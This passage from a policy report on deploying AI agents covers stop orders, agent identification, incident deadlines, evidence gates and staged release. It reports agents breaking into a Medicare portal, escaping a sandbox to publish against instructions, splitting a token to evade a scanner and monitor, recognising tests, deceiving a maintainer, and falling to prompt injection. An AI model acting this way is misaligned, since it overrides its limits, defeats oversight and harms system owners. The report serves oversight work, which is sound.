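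Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, had a similar worry about military contracts. He was concerned that a model could "just stop in the middle of an operation" if an operator violated the terms of service (iTnews, *AI contract restrictions could threaten military missions, US official says*). He was describing a theoretical possibility, during a dispute between his department and Anthropic over restrictions on the use of its models.

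A supervisor therefore needs two kinds of stop order. A wind-down order would give the agent a few minutes to carry out a fallback like the one described earlier for the purchasing agent. A cut-off order, for emergencies, would immediately revoke all the agent's access.

If the link to the supervisor fails, neither order can get through, so the operator has to program the response in advance, as with a drone. The supervisor's system could send the harness a signal every minute, and the harness could begin a wind-down after missing several in a row. An agent that only reads public pages could safely run longer without a signal.

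Many agents also depend on a connection to a model that runs on its developer's servers. If that connection fails, the model can no longer determine the agent's next step, so an ordinary program has to carry out the wind-down without it.

A tester can check all this by cutting each link during a task. A commentary in War on the Rocks similarly proposes that commanders build trust in military agents by observing how they perform when cut off from command. A commander may want such an agent to continue its mission, but an agent working on other people's systems should usually pass only if it stops and leaves things in order.

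### Identifying an agent to a website

The California DMV requires driverless test cars to have a way to display or communicate the owner's or operator's details after a collision. Websites rarely get comparable information about an agent. Staufer and colleagues examined 30 agents and found no documented practice of disclosing that the visitor is an AI for 21 of them. Seven published stable names and network addresses that could let a site recognise them, while six presented themselves as a Chrome-like browser. Digital Commerce 360 (2026) points out that this makes it harder for retailers to detect fraud and to work out who is responsible when something goes wrong.

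*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, 2024) proposes giving each *instance* of an AI system, such as a single chat session, its own identifier, much as each individual Boeing 747 has one. Chan considers the case for identifiers strongest where agents make financial transactions or contact real people. According to *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024), an identifier could indicate only that some agent is involved, or it could link an action to a particular agent and its user, developer and deployer.

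Identifiers would also help after an incident. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), also by Chan and co-authors, explains that identifiers would make it possible to act against only the agent causing harm, just as an operating system can restrict a single program. Without them, a website may have to block every agent from the same company.

*AICID* (2026), a prototype for AI systems that contribute to scientific papers, shows what a record might contain. It lists the agent's name and type, the underlying model and its version, the linked human operator, and the agent's published work. The model version would be especially useful to a regulator because it would reveal updates that might make earlier test results outdated.

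A name alone is easy to copy, so the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is developing signed requests. Under its *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (2026), the operator creates a pair of matching keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other at a standard address. The agent's software signs each request with the secret key and states where to find the public one. The website fetches the public key and checks the signature. If the signature is valid, the request came from someone who holds the operator's secret key, and the website can admit, slow down or refuse the request.

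This was still a draft in September 2026, although the working group had aimed to finish its specifications by April. It replaced *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026), a proposal that Meunier and Major had last revised in August. A companion draft, the IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), would let operators publish an agent's purpose and how often it is likely to send requests. Of the agents that Staufer and colleagues examined, only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests.

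### A website's right to refuse

Website operators can already ask automated visitors to stay away by publishing a file called robots.txt, but compliance is voluntary. The file was designed for crawlers, programs that collect pages in bulk. Perplexity, whose Comet browser can shop for a user, argues that such an assistant works "just like a human assistant" and need not obey the file.

Amazon complained that Perplexity's Comet browser did not identify itself as an agent, and sued the company in November 2025. In March 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco provisionally barred Comet from customers' Amazon accounts, reasoning that permission from a customer was not permission from Amazon. An appeals court suspended the order later that month.

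Perplexity's comparison is partly persuasive, since a customer may reasonably want help with her own account. Amazon also sells its own shopping assistance, and a retailer that can recognise agents can block its rivals' agents or make prices harder to compare. But a human assistant can't open a thousand sessions at once, and the retailer has to deal with any fraud or mistaken orders.

The case for a website's right to refuse agents is stronger during a test than after release, because the website's owner is a third party. A regulator could require testers to identify their agents and obey any refusal, and leave disputes over released shopping agents to the courts and competition authorities. Voluntary identification would work badly, because a website could block an agent that identifies itself but admit one that imitates Chrome.

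### Objections to identifiers

The privacy objection is that a permanent identifier would let websites link a person's visits. If the same agent contacted a clinic, a divorce lawyer and a recruiter, the three could combine what they knew about its user. Operators could avoid this by using a different identifier for each website. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which work only within one domain, from global ones, which work anywhere on the internet. The operator would keep the list that connects identifiers to users, and a court could order the operator to identify the user behind a harmful visit. Remote identification for American drones works similarly.

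This would still leave the operator with a sensitive record of its users' activity. It would also do little for someone who runs an agent from her own web domain, because her signature would identify her. She would need a service that signs requests for many people.

Signatures are hard to forge, but anyone who steals an agent's secret key can sign as that agent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* also warns that attackers could use identifiers to target particular agents and their users. Agents can also leak credentials themselves. In AISI's July tests, one left an access token in public. The operator should therefore keep the secret key on a separate proxy that signs requests for the agent, so the agent can't read or share the key.

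Criminals won't sign their agents' requests honestly, if at all. Number plates have the same weakness, but they help the police because nearly every car has one. The comparison only partly works online because people browse without signatures, so a website that refused all unsigned visitors would refuse people too. It could instead require either a signature or proof of being human before risky actions such as opening an account, though this would inconvenience human visitors somewhat.

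Even a tester who complies can't guarantee that every request carries a signature. A signing proxy could have identified AISI's agents, which were deliberately given internet access. It would probably not have identified the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they reached the internet by an unintended route.

### Someone to call

An outsider who has a problem with an agent needs a way to reach someone who can stop it. California requires robotaxi companies to answer emergency officials within 30 seconds. This deadline is practical partly because only officials use the line, and they can see which car is causing the trouble. Anyone might have a complaint about an online agent, and many people would not know whose it was.

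A large operator could afford the staff. If its agents completed ten million sessions a day and one in 10,000 led to a six-minute call, the 1,000 daily calls would take 100 hours, or about four people on calls at any given time. Answering within 30 seconds would take a few more people. A small firm would struggle, because keeping one person on duty at all times takes about five employees, but several firms could share a service.

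A competitor could flood an operator's complaint line with false complaints or demand that the operator stop a harmless agent. To limit the disruption, the operator could use an online form in which a website enters the agent's identifier. The operator's software would immediately pause that agent's access to that website, and a person could review the complaint later. A false complaint would then delay only one user on one website.

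The 30-second human answer could be reserved for organisations such as hospitals, banks and power companies that have registered in advance. Similarly, an official in California who wants to send geofencing messages first notifies the company, which has 30 business days to provide the necessary information.

An order to leave an area may work better online than on the road. The operator adds the website's address to a blocklist, and its proxy stops all its agents from visiting. California's two-minute deadline for passing on an order would be realistic, and an agent, unlike a car, doesn't have to travel out of the area. The website's owner could prove control of the address by placing a code on the site, as companies that issue security certificates already require. The owner could then exclude agents only from that site. An agent halfway through a booking might need a minute to complete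 or cancel it.

The order would not have helped the open-source maintainer whom AISI's agent deceived, because the maintainer did not own GitHub. People in that position need a personal version of the order, in which a request to stop adds their email address or username to a list that all the operator's agents must check. To use it, they would still have to know that they were dealing with an agent.

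### Deadlines for telling the authorities

The main AI laws give developers between one day and 15 days to report a serious incident.

| Rule | Deadline | Who gets the report |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 after serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Authority in the country where the incident happened |
| EU code of practice for models with systemic risk (voluntary) | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach | AI Office |
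| California's frontier AI law | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority such as the police |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | State regulator |

These deadlines generally start when the developer learns of the incident, so a company that monitors its agents poorly may report an incident long after it happened and still meet the deadline. The California and New York laws also mostly cover incidents that involve injury or catastrophic harm, so they usually wouldn't cover a break-in that hurts nobody. These rules generally don't require the developer to tell the owner of the affected server.

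### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into an Australian government website. After failing to get non-public data from another agency, it turned to a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and found a way to run commands on the server without a password. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from documents tabled in parliament.

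| Australian time | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5 am (18 June in the United States) | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident after reviewing past test and training runs |
| 10 September, 2:42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at a public address for security tip-offs |
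| 11 September, 2:12 pm | Agency staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox |
| 15 September, 5:26 pm | After confirming the flaw, the agency informs the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cyber security |
| 15 September, 6 pm | The agency takes the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the incident |

OpenAI told the agency that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. It found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records. The harm seems to have been limited, but the portal stayed online for nearly five weeks after OpenAI recorded the incident, and someone else could have exploited the flaw.

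OpenAI accounted for nearly all the delay. It took up to 54 days to discover the incident and at least another 29 to report it, while the agency closed the portal less than six days after the email arrived. A reporting deadline could have shortened only the time between discovery and reporting. Earlier discovery would have required better monitoring by OpenAI or the agency. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government is also investigating why its own systems missed the breach. With a signed request, the agency might have known whom to call, but only after someone had noticed the intrusion.

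OpenAI wanted to finish its investigation before giving agencies a detailed account, but now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). A rule could require a short notice to the system's owner within 72 hours of discovery, with details to follow. Some early notices would be wrong, but an unnecessary check does much less harm than leaving a known flaw open.

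By 18 September OpenAI had reportedly set deadlines of six business days for publishing incidents "ready for disclosure" and 12 for those that needed a minor investigation. A deadline 12 business days after 12 August would have fallen on 28 August, 13 days before the email. But these deadlines do little to prevent delays if the company decides when an incident is ready.

Private notice and publication should also have separate deadlines, because publishing a flaw before anyone has fixed it helps attackers. An agency official planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. That was reasonable while the portal was still vulnerable, but as a permanent rule it would let either side suppress an embarrassing incident. A fixed publication date, with a short extension if the repair is unfinished, would prevent that.

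The recipient needs a working contact point as well. OpenAI's email sat for a day and a half in an inbox that staff checked only once a day. A regulator that requires developers to give urgent notice should therefore run a staffed line itself and pass each warning on to the affected system's owner.

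## Evidence: deciding when an agent may move to the next stage

Records of refused actions, complaints and incidents help a developer decide whether an agent is ready for more users, access or autonomy. The decision is easier to trust if the developer sets the rules for it before collecting the evidence. These rules cover what counts as a failure, how many failures would be acceptable at the next stage, how many trials are needed to show that the agent stays within that limit, and who decides.

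Existing gates tend to be clearer about who decides than about how much evidence is enough. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until safeguards "sufficiently" reduce the risks. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development. An internal advisory group recommends the safeguards, company leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. An outsider cannot tell from these rules how many clean tests are sufficient.

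### What a clean record proves

The *rule of three*, which European drone regulators apply to flight hours, also works for an agent's tasks if the tasks are independent, meaning that a failure on one doesn't change the chance of a failure on another. After n tasks without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, because an agent that failed at that rate would have only about a 5% chance, (1 − 3/n)ⁿ, of completing all n tasks without a failure. The true rate may be far below 3/n, but a tester can't tell that from the record alone.

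California sets a minimum of 50,000 test miles for light vehicles. Completing them without a failure shows, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is no higher than about one in 16,700 miles. That is useful for common events such as hard braking but almost useless for deaths. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports a calculation by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, that starts from 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, about the rate for human drivers. Autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are no worse. This would take a hundred cars more than 12 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour. Driving only 50,000 miles without a death is compatible with a death rate about 5,500 times the human one.

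Injuries are more common than deaths, so a company can learn about them sooner. RAND puts the rate for human drivers at 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, and a fleet could show that it matches this rate by driving 3.9 million miles without an injury.

Driverless Future, a website about self-driving cars, calls conclusions like RAND's untenable in their usual form. The calculation does consider only a car's mileage and leaves out everything else known about the car, such as how it handled thousands of simulated near-collisions. But a company that wants to count its simulations as evidence has to argue that they resemble real driving, and the rule of three can't show whether they do.

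Suppose a developer sells the purchasing agent to many firms, each with limits like those in the earlier sheet. The developer defines a serious failure as an unwanted order that the firm could not cancel. A pilot handles 10,000 tasks a week and runs for three weeks without a serious failure. With 30,000 clean tasks, the bound on the failure rate is 1 in 10,000. If the agent then goes on general sale and handles a million tasks a day, a rate at that bound would mean 100 serious failures a day. Lowering the bound to one a day would take three million clean tasks, or nearly six years at the pilot's pace.

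The size of the next stage matters as much as the agent's record so far. After n tasks without a failure, a stage of N tasks could produce up to about 3N/n failures. After 30,000 clean tasks, for example, a second stage of 30,000 could produce up to about three failures, and one of 300,000 could produce about 30. A developer that can tolerate only three failures should make the next stage no larger than the number of clean tasks so far.

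A gate can allow one failure, but the developer should decide that at the start. The bound on the failure rate is then about 4.7/n, so supporting the same claim takes about 47,000 tasks instead of 30,000. Repeating the pilot until it has no failures is much worse than allowing one. An agent with a true failure rate of one in 10,000 tasks has a 5% chance of completing the three-week pilot without a failure, but a 40% chance of doing so at least once if allowed up to ten attempts. Developers often make a repair between attempts and feel entitled to start again, but starting again is fair only if the repair worked.

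The calculation also assumes that someone notices every failure. If reviewers read a random 5% of the pilot's tasks and find nothing wrong, they have checked 1,500 tasks, so the bound is 1 in 500.

When a test does produce failures, it gives a range for the failure rate. Agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of AISI's 122 runs, or 8.2%. Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions, gives a 95% interval of about 4.5% to 14.4%, so the top of the range is about three times the bottom. This interval would not apply to an ordinary product, because the safeguards against hacking were off and one of the seven models accounted for nine of the ten runs with unsanctioned actions. The formula also assumes that the runs were independent, but they influenced one another.

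### Tasks that fail together

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* objects to this kind of counting in principle. The paper considers it infeasible to measure the safety of software as if its failures were random, as they can be in mechanical parts. Software failures are systematic, meaning that each has a cause that remains until someone changes the design.

Tasks arrive more or less at random, so even a fixed fault will show up at some measurable rate, but that rate depends on the mix of customers and tasks in the pilot. Suppose the 30,000 tasks came from 300 firms with 100 tasks each, and the only serious fault depends on how a firm has set up its ordering system. The pilot then amounts to 300 trials, and the upper bound on the share of affected firms is 1 in 100. In an affected firm, the agent might get every order wrong.

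The mix of tasks can mislead in the same way. Suppose 1,000 of the pilot's tasks involved replacing a cancelled order and the rest were routine. For replacements alone, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 1,000. If the agent later handles a million tasks a day and a fifth are replacements, that bound allows up to 600 failed replacements a day.

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* proposes assigning a probability to each condition in the domain and drawing test cases accordingly. In its example, two testers of an image classifier reported 94% and 86%. Both could have arrived at the true figure for Germany, 90.7%, by weighting their results by the country's actual ratio of cats to dogs. A purchasing agent's developer could estimate the probability of each condition from old orders. For a general-purpose agent, nobody knows the right probabilities, and they change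 whenever customers find a new use for it.

### People and agents that look for gaps

Customers in a pilot may read every order in the first week and hardly any by the tenth, so failures that they caught during the pilot will get through later. Attackers adapt faster than customers do. If a hidden instruction has a 1 in 10,000 chance of fooling the agent and an attacker sends 10,000 independent variants, the chance that at least one works is 63%, and the attacker can then use the successful variant everywhere. For attacks, a gate should therefore specify how much time and money skilled testers spent trying to fool the agent and what they achieved, rather than rely on a success rate on ordinary tasks.

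An agent can also keep looking for a way round an obstacle. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work for very long periods. In one task, it was told to post its results only to Slack, an office messaging service, but it followed the project's general instructions and published them on GitHub. The sandbox, an isolated environment, should have prevented this, and earlier models had given up. This model found a weakness in the sandbox after an hour, so it would have passed a test that stopped after half an hour.

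In another case, a scanner detected an access token and blocked the same model. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them when it ran the program. Each step could look acceptable to a monitor that checked one action at a time. OpenAI found that its existing tests had not captured such failures. For long tasks, the test for moving to the next stage should count whole tasks of the length customers will use, because individually harmless actions are poor evidence that a task ended well.

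### Models that recognise a test

A clean record in simulation is weaker evidence if the model behaves well because it detects the simulation. Suppose a model completes 30,000 simulated tasks without a failure but recognises 90% of them as tests. Only the other 3,000 tasks then provide evidence about its behaviour outside simulation, so the upper bound on its failure rate there rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000.

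The 90% is hard to measure. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI wants developers to track how often models recognise tests and to set thresholds that block further progress. A developer can search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but the model may recognise a test without mentioning it. OpenAI's research list, *Safety Systems*, describes a study of models' reasoning about how a task will be monitored or rewarded. Such reasoning seems to involve several overlapping processes, so a detector for one would probably miss others.

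Training a model not to mention tests could make matters worse, because it might stop the remarks without changing the behaviour. A safer check is to give the model pairs of tasks that differ only in how artificial they look. If it breaks its limits more often in the realistic tasks, the developer should disregard the rate from the artificial ones. A small pilot with real customers avoids much of the problem but exposes them to whatever the simulation missed.

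Mistaking a real environment for a simulation is dangerous too. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 took the real internet for a simulation and attacked real systems. A gate should therefore require good behaviour whether or not the model believes its surroundings are real.

### What groups of agents do

Testing one agent 30,000 times shows little about 1,000 agents working at once. Ten agents can form 45 pairs, while 1,000 can form nearly 500,000, and a single shared file or message board can connect them all. Agents can also fail as a group without any contact. If 1,000 purchasing agents see the same mistaken low price, they may all order from one supplier without any agent exceeding its own limits. The supplier could then run out of stock and cancel orders that hospitals needed.

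For this kind of failure, one trial is a run of the whole group. Twenty clean runs with 1,000 agents each give an upper bound of 15% on the chance of failure per run, even though they include 20,000 agents in total. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 300 clean runs. Few developers will pay for that, and if the failure occurs only above a certain number of agents, testing smaller, cheaper groups won't reveal it.

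OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes testing groups by having teams of the company's strongest models try to reach the live internet, escape security boundaries or contact agents they should be isolated from. This tests the barriers well, because the models are trying to break them, but it doesn't show whether agents with ordinary jobs would begin to cooperate without any such instruction, as they did in July. A developer could reduce its dependence on group tests by capping the number of copies of an agent and giving them no shared place to write.

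### Changes that send an agent back

Evidence applies to the version that produced it. *Change control* is the practice of deciding in advance which changes need fresh evidence, and how much. For the purchasing agent, a reasonable scheme might look like this:

| Change | Evidence that still applies | Where the agent restarts |
|---|---|---|
| New or retrained model | Tests of the order system and other outside controls | Closed tests, then the pilot |
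| New instructions or harness | The same, if those controls run separately | Closed tests, then a short pilot |
| New tool that can pay, send or delete | Record on tasks where the tool is unavailable | Pilot |
| Access to new data | Record on tasks without that data | Closed tests for dangerous combinations |
| Higher spending cap | How often the agent errs, but not what an error costs | Pilot at the new cap |
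| More copies, or contact between them | Single-agent record | Group test |
| Permission withdrawn | Nearly all | No restart, but a check that the fallback still works |

Developers' own rules are looser. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI must revise its report on a model if further training changes the model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk. It also reconsiders the reports on its most capable models at least every six months. Revising a report keeps it current but does not withdraw the agent from users while the developer retests it.

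An update can be less safe than its predecessor. In an interview quoted by the newsletter writer thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and more inclined to go ahead without permission.

Frequent updates limit the evidence a developer can gather. If the purchasing agent gets a new model every two weeks, no version completes more than 20,000 pilot tasks, and the bound never falls below about 1 in 6,700. The developer could also count tasks completed by earlier versions, but at a reduced weight. Suppose each update halves the weight of all earlier tasks, and each version completes 10,000 clean tasks. The weighted total is 10,000 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …), which never exceeds 20,000 however long the agent runs. The factor of one half is only a guess, and after a large change to the model,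 earlier tasks might warrant a weight near zero.

A widely used agent can rebuild its track record faster. If 1% of a million daily tasks go to the new version, it completes 30,000 in three days. But these tasks are real customers' orders, so closed tests should come first. The new version could also run in *shadow mode*, proposing orders for real tasks while the old version places them. This harms nobody, but it doesn't show how the new version would react to the consequences of its own orders.

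Another approach ties the gates to the model's capabilities. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders have proposed that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set capability threshold. They would measure capability mainly by *perplexity*, which indicates how well a model predicts the next part of a text. The company's chief scientist acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the scores OpenAI has published. A simpler objection for agents is that adding a payment tool doesn't change the model's perplexity, even though it lets the agent spend money.

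Developers also need evidence that their repairs work. OpenAI tested its new monitoring by replaying the recorded Hugging Face incident. This is a sensible minimum, but it is limited evidence because a monitor should do well on the case that prompted its design. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* also describes a September incident in which a model reached the live internet by a different route and the monitor flagged it within 15 minutes. That is better evidence, though one success in one trial is compatible with a detection rate as low as 5%.

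### Arguing instead of counting

A safety case can use evidence that the rule of three leaves out. For the purchasing agent, the main claim might be that unwanted orders will cost customers very little. The developer would support it with four smaller claims. The order system refuses anything above €500 whatever the model outputs, and engineers can check this by inspecting and testing the system, which is ordinary software. Suppliers' free text never reaches the model, which closes the easiest route for hidden instructions. A stand-down drill has shown that a buyer can stop the agent. The pilot supports only the remaining claim, that serious failures occur less than once in 10,000 tasks.

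If each of the 100 possible failures a day is one order of at most €500, the total loss is at most €50,000 a day, or 5 cents per task. The argument about the cap also holds for a new model. It would fail if the order system had a fault, or if something worse than a wasted order could happen, such as a hospital running out of gloves. A good case would address both possibilities.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes how a developer can argue that an advanced model is safe. The simplest argument is that the system isn't capable enough to cause catastrophic harm. For more dangerous systems, the developer has to argue that the safeguards work or that the system won't use its capabilities to do harm. For hacking, the argument from limited capability is becoming harder to make. By August 2026 OpenAI had preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the company's Critical threshold, according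 to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The company held back its largest planned training run while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. This applies a stage gate within training, and it relies on the larger run not producing behaviour that the smaller ones never showed.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls "an aspirational north star".

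*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the journalist 卜, describes OpenAI's procedure for reviewing training runs. Each run needs a safety case covering training methods, containment and monitoring. Another staff member then writes a dissent report on its weaknesses, and the training team has to respond. The reviewers include a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the safety case. The team also needs a plan for immediately pausing every affected run if a new problem, such as a security flaw, undermines the safety case.

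That last requirement improves on a one-time approval because it ties the permission to the assumptions behind it. But the proposal covers only reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model. For that use, OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it reaches the public.

### Objections to safety cases

The people who write a safety case usually want it to succeed. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that those preparing its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. OpenAI's dissent report directly addresses this problem, but the dissenter and everyone with a veto work for the company.

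Outside assessors could help. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, including Apollo Research, whose work will complement the company's safety cases. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists four claims that Apollo will test:

- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not provoke subversion.
- Models have not attempted it in internal use.
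- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The third claim depends heavily on the fourth, since seeing no attempts is reassuring only if someone would have noticed them. Apollo may publish its conclusions, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but not findings just because they are unfavourable. thezvi objects that the assessors still have less than the employee-level access Sam Altman promised.

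A list can cover every known danger and still omit the most important one. thezvi doubts that doing everything on OpenAI's list would add up to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, though he would still like the company to do it. He also wants an attempted violation to count as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. Counting attempts would also make the statistics more useful, because attempts are more frequent than successes and a developer can learn from them sooner.

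A safety case covers a system in a given context, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). A general-purpose agent has no single context, so its developer has to write a case for each job or rely on limits that hold in every job. The purchasing agent's case was easy to write because the order system could cap the damage, but no comparable system limits the damage a web-browsing agent could do by emailing strangers.

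David Robinson, who oversaw OpenAI's safety reports for 12 launches before he resigned, rejects the practice of learning from limited releases. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* quotes him as saying it "guarantees periodic failures". He wants AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants, with enough layers of protection that one person's error can't cause a disaster. OpenAI had defended the practice in July, arguing that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so developers need limited, closely monitored use to find what the tests missed.

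OpenAI is probably right about the purchasing agent, whose failures are small and mostly reversible. Robinson's objection is much stronger for an agent that could damage a power grid or publish stolen medical records. Developers can't acceptably measure such an agent's failure rate through trials, because even one failure would be too many. Before exposing outsiders to the agent, the developer has to show that it cannot take the dangerous action. OpenAI concedes that it is hard to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because unexpected complexity emerges at each new level of capability.

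## Release in practice: how laboratories widen, pause and withdraw access

Staged release in AI began in 2019 with GPT-2, an OpenAI model that could write a few coherent paragraphs but had no tools to act with. Laboratories now use the same approach for agents that operate a browser and for models that can break into well-protected systems. They mostly set their own conditions for release, and in 2026 they had to pause or withdraw several models.

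### GPT-2 and its four stages

OpenAI built GPT-2 in four sizes and worried that people would use the larger ones for fake news, impersonation and automated abuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how the company published the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, in February. Versions with 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters followed in May, August and November. The gaps gave researchers time to study each version before a stronger one came out. According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI had not planned this from the start; it first withheld the full model and only began to speak of a "staged release" in May.

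Four research organisations got early access to the larger versions. Under OpenAI's standard agreement, a partner could use the model only for approved internal research, had to report every four weeks, and had to submit any paper for a safety review 30 days before sending it to a publisher. The agreement limited OpenAI's liability but not the partner's. Its terms covered permission, operating limits and communication, and left supervision to the partner's staff. They did not bind the public, who could download each version once OpenAI published it.

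The evidence for the last stage of GPT-2's release was mixed. In a Cornell survey, people rated the largest version's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for the next largest and 6.07 for the one below that. OpenAI treated the small final increase as a reason to release. But a developer who compares each stage only with the previous one could justify releasing almost any model by taking small enough steps. Other findings weighed against release. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. In August OpenAI had estimated that a detector of machine-written text would need to be at least 99.9% accurate to be useful, but by November its own detector had reached only about 95%.

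OpenAI warned in August that misuse or a partner's findings could change its plan, but did not say which findings would be serious enough. It went ahead with the plan in November because it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then others had released larger language models, so further delay would have achieved little. OpenAI kept to its plan partly to give other developers a complete example of a staged release.

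People still disagree about whether OpenAI's caution in releasing GPT-2 was necessary. In *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, Nolan (2025) reports that OpenAI later described its treatment of GPT-2 as outsized caution. Miles Brundage, who had helped to plan the release, replied that OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared lessons at each one. The lack of visible misuse can't settle the question, because GPT-2 may have been harmless or the delay may have helped. OpenAI also admitted that it could not observe the most skilled attackers.

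Most companies now run their strongest models on their own servers, and the term "staged release" has become vaguer. *Staged release*, a forum post, points out that it can mean starting with a weaker version, fewer users, or some functions switched off. Developers can also start agents with less autonomy.

### A browser agent, from pilot to product

Anthropic let developers try a model that could operate a computer in October 2024, and OpenAI released a browser agent, Operator, to some American subscribers in January 2025. Anthropic's Chrome extension, which began as a pilot in August 2025, is better documented because the company published attack rates both when the pilot began and after widening access.

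Anthropic opened its Claude for Chrome pilot to 1,000 Max plan subscribers. The company was mainly concerned about *prompt injection*, in which attackers hide instructions in web pages and emails. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* describes 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. In one successful attack, the agent followed instructions in an email to delete the user's messages for security reasons.

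These tests used a mode in which the agent acted without asking. By default, it asked before publishing, buying or sharing personal data. Users chose which sites it could visit, and Anthropic blocked some categories, including financial services. The pilot's conditions on location and supervision were therefore reasonable, although they protected users more than the owners of the sites the agent visited. Willison, a software developer and blogger, called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that such a product was a good idea without completely reliable protection. Anthropic said it wanted rates "much closer to zero" before it widened access, but set no figure.

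By late August 2026 the Claude in Chrome extension was available on every paid plan. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, no attack in the test from the pilot period succeeded against three of its newer models, so Anthropic stopped using it. In a harder test, attacks that reached Opus 5 succeeded 3.8% of the time without extra safeguards and never with them. With the safeguards, attacks on Fable 5 succeeded 0.3% of the time, and Anthropic judged all the successful attacks to be low-severity.

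In November 2025, Anthropic launched a new version of the extension and reported significant progress against prompt injection. But on the later, harder test, Opus 4.5, a model from that month, failed 16.7% of the time with the strongest safeguards then available. An attack rate therefore means little without the test that produced it, and a release gate needs harder tests as attackers improve.

Anthropic also increased the agent's autonomy when it made the extension generally available. An automated check now approves actions by default, though users can go back to approving them manually. Anthropic's study of paid testers suggests the automated check may be safer than relying on tired users. But if harm rises, the cause will be harder to find because the users and the agent's autonomy changed at the same time.

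### Models for selected organisations

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, to a limited group for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. Anthropic chose the participants and committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

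On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) says that each maintains software where a successful attack could be catastrophic, and that each had to meet security requirements, which the announcement does not list. The first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. These are good reasons to help defenders quickly, but weaker evidence that a larger group would keep the model safe from misuse. If each partner independently had a 1% chance a year of letting an attacker use its access, the chance of at least one such case in a year would be about 39% with 50 partners and 87% with 200.

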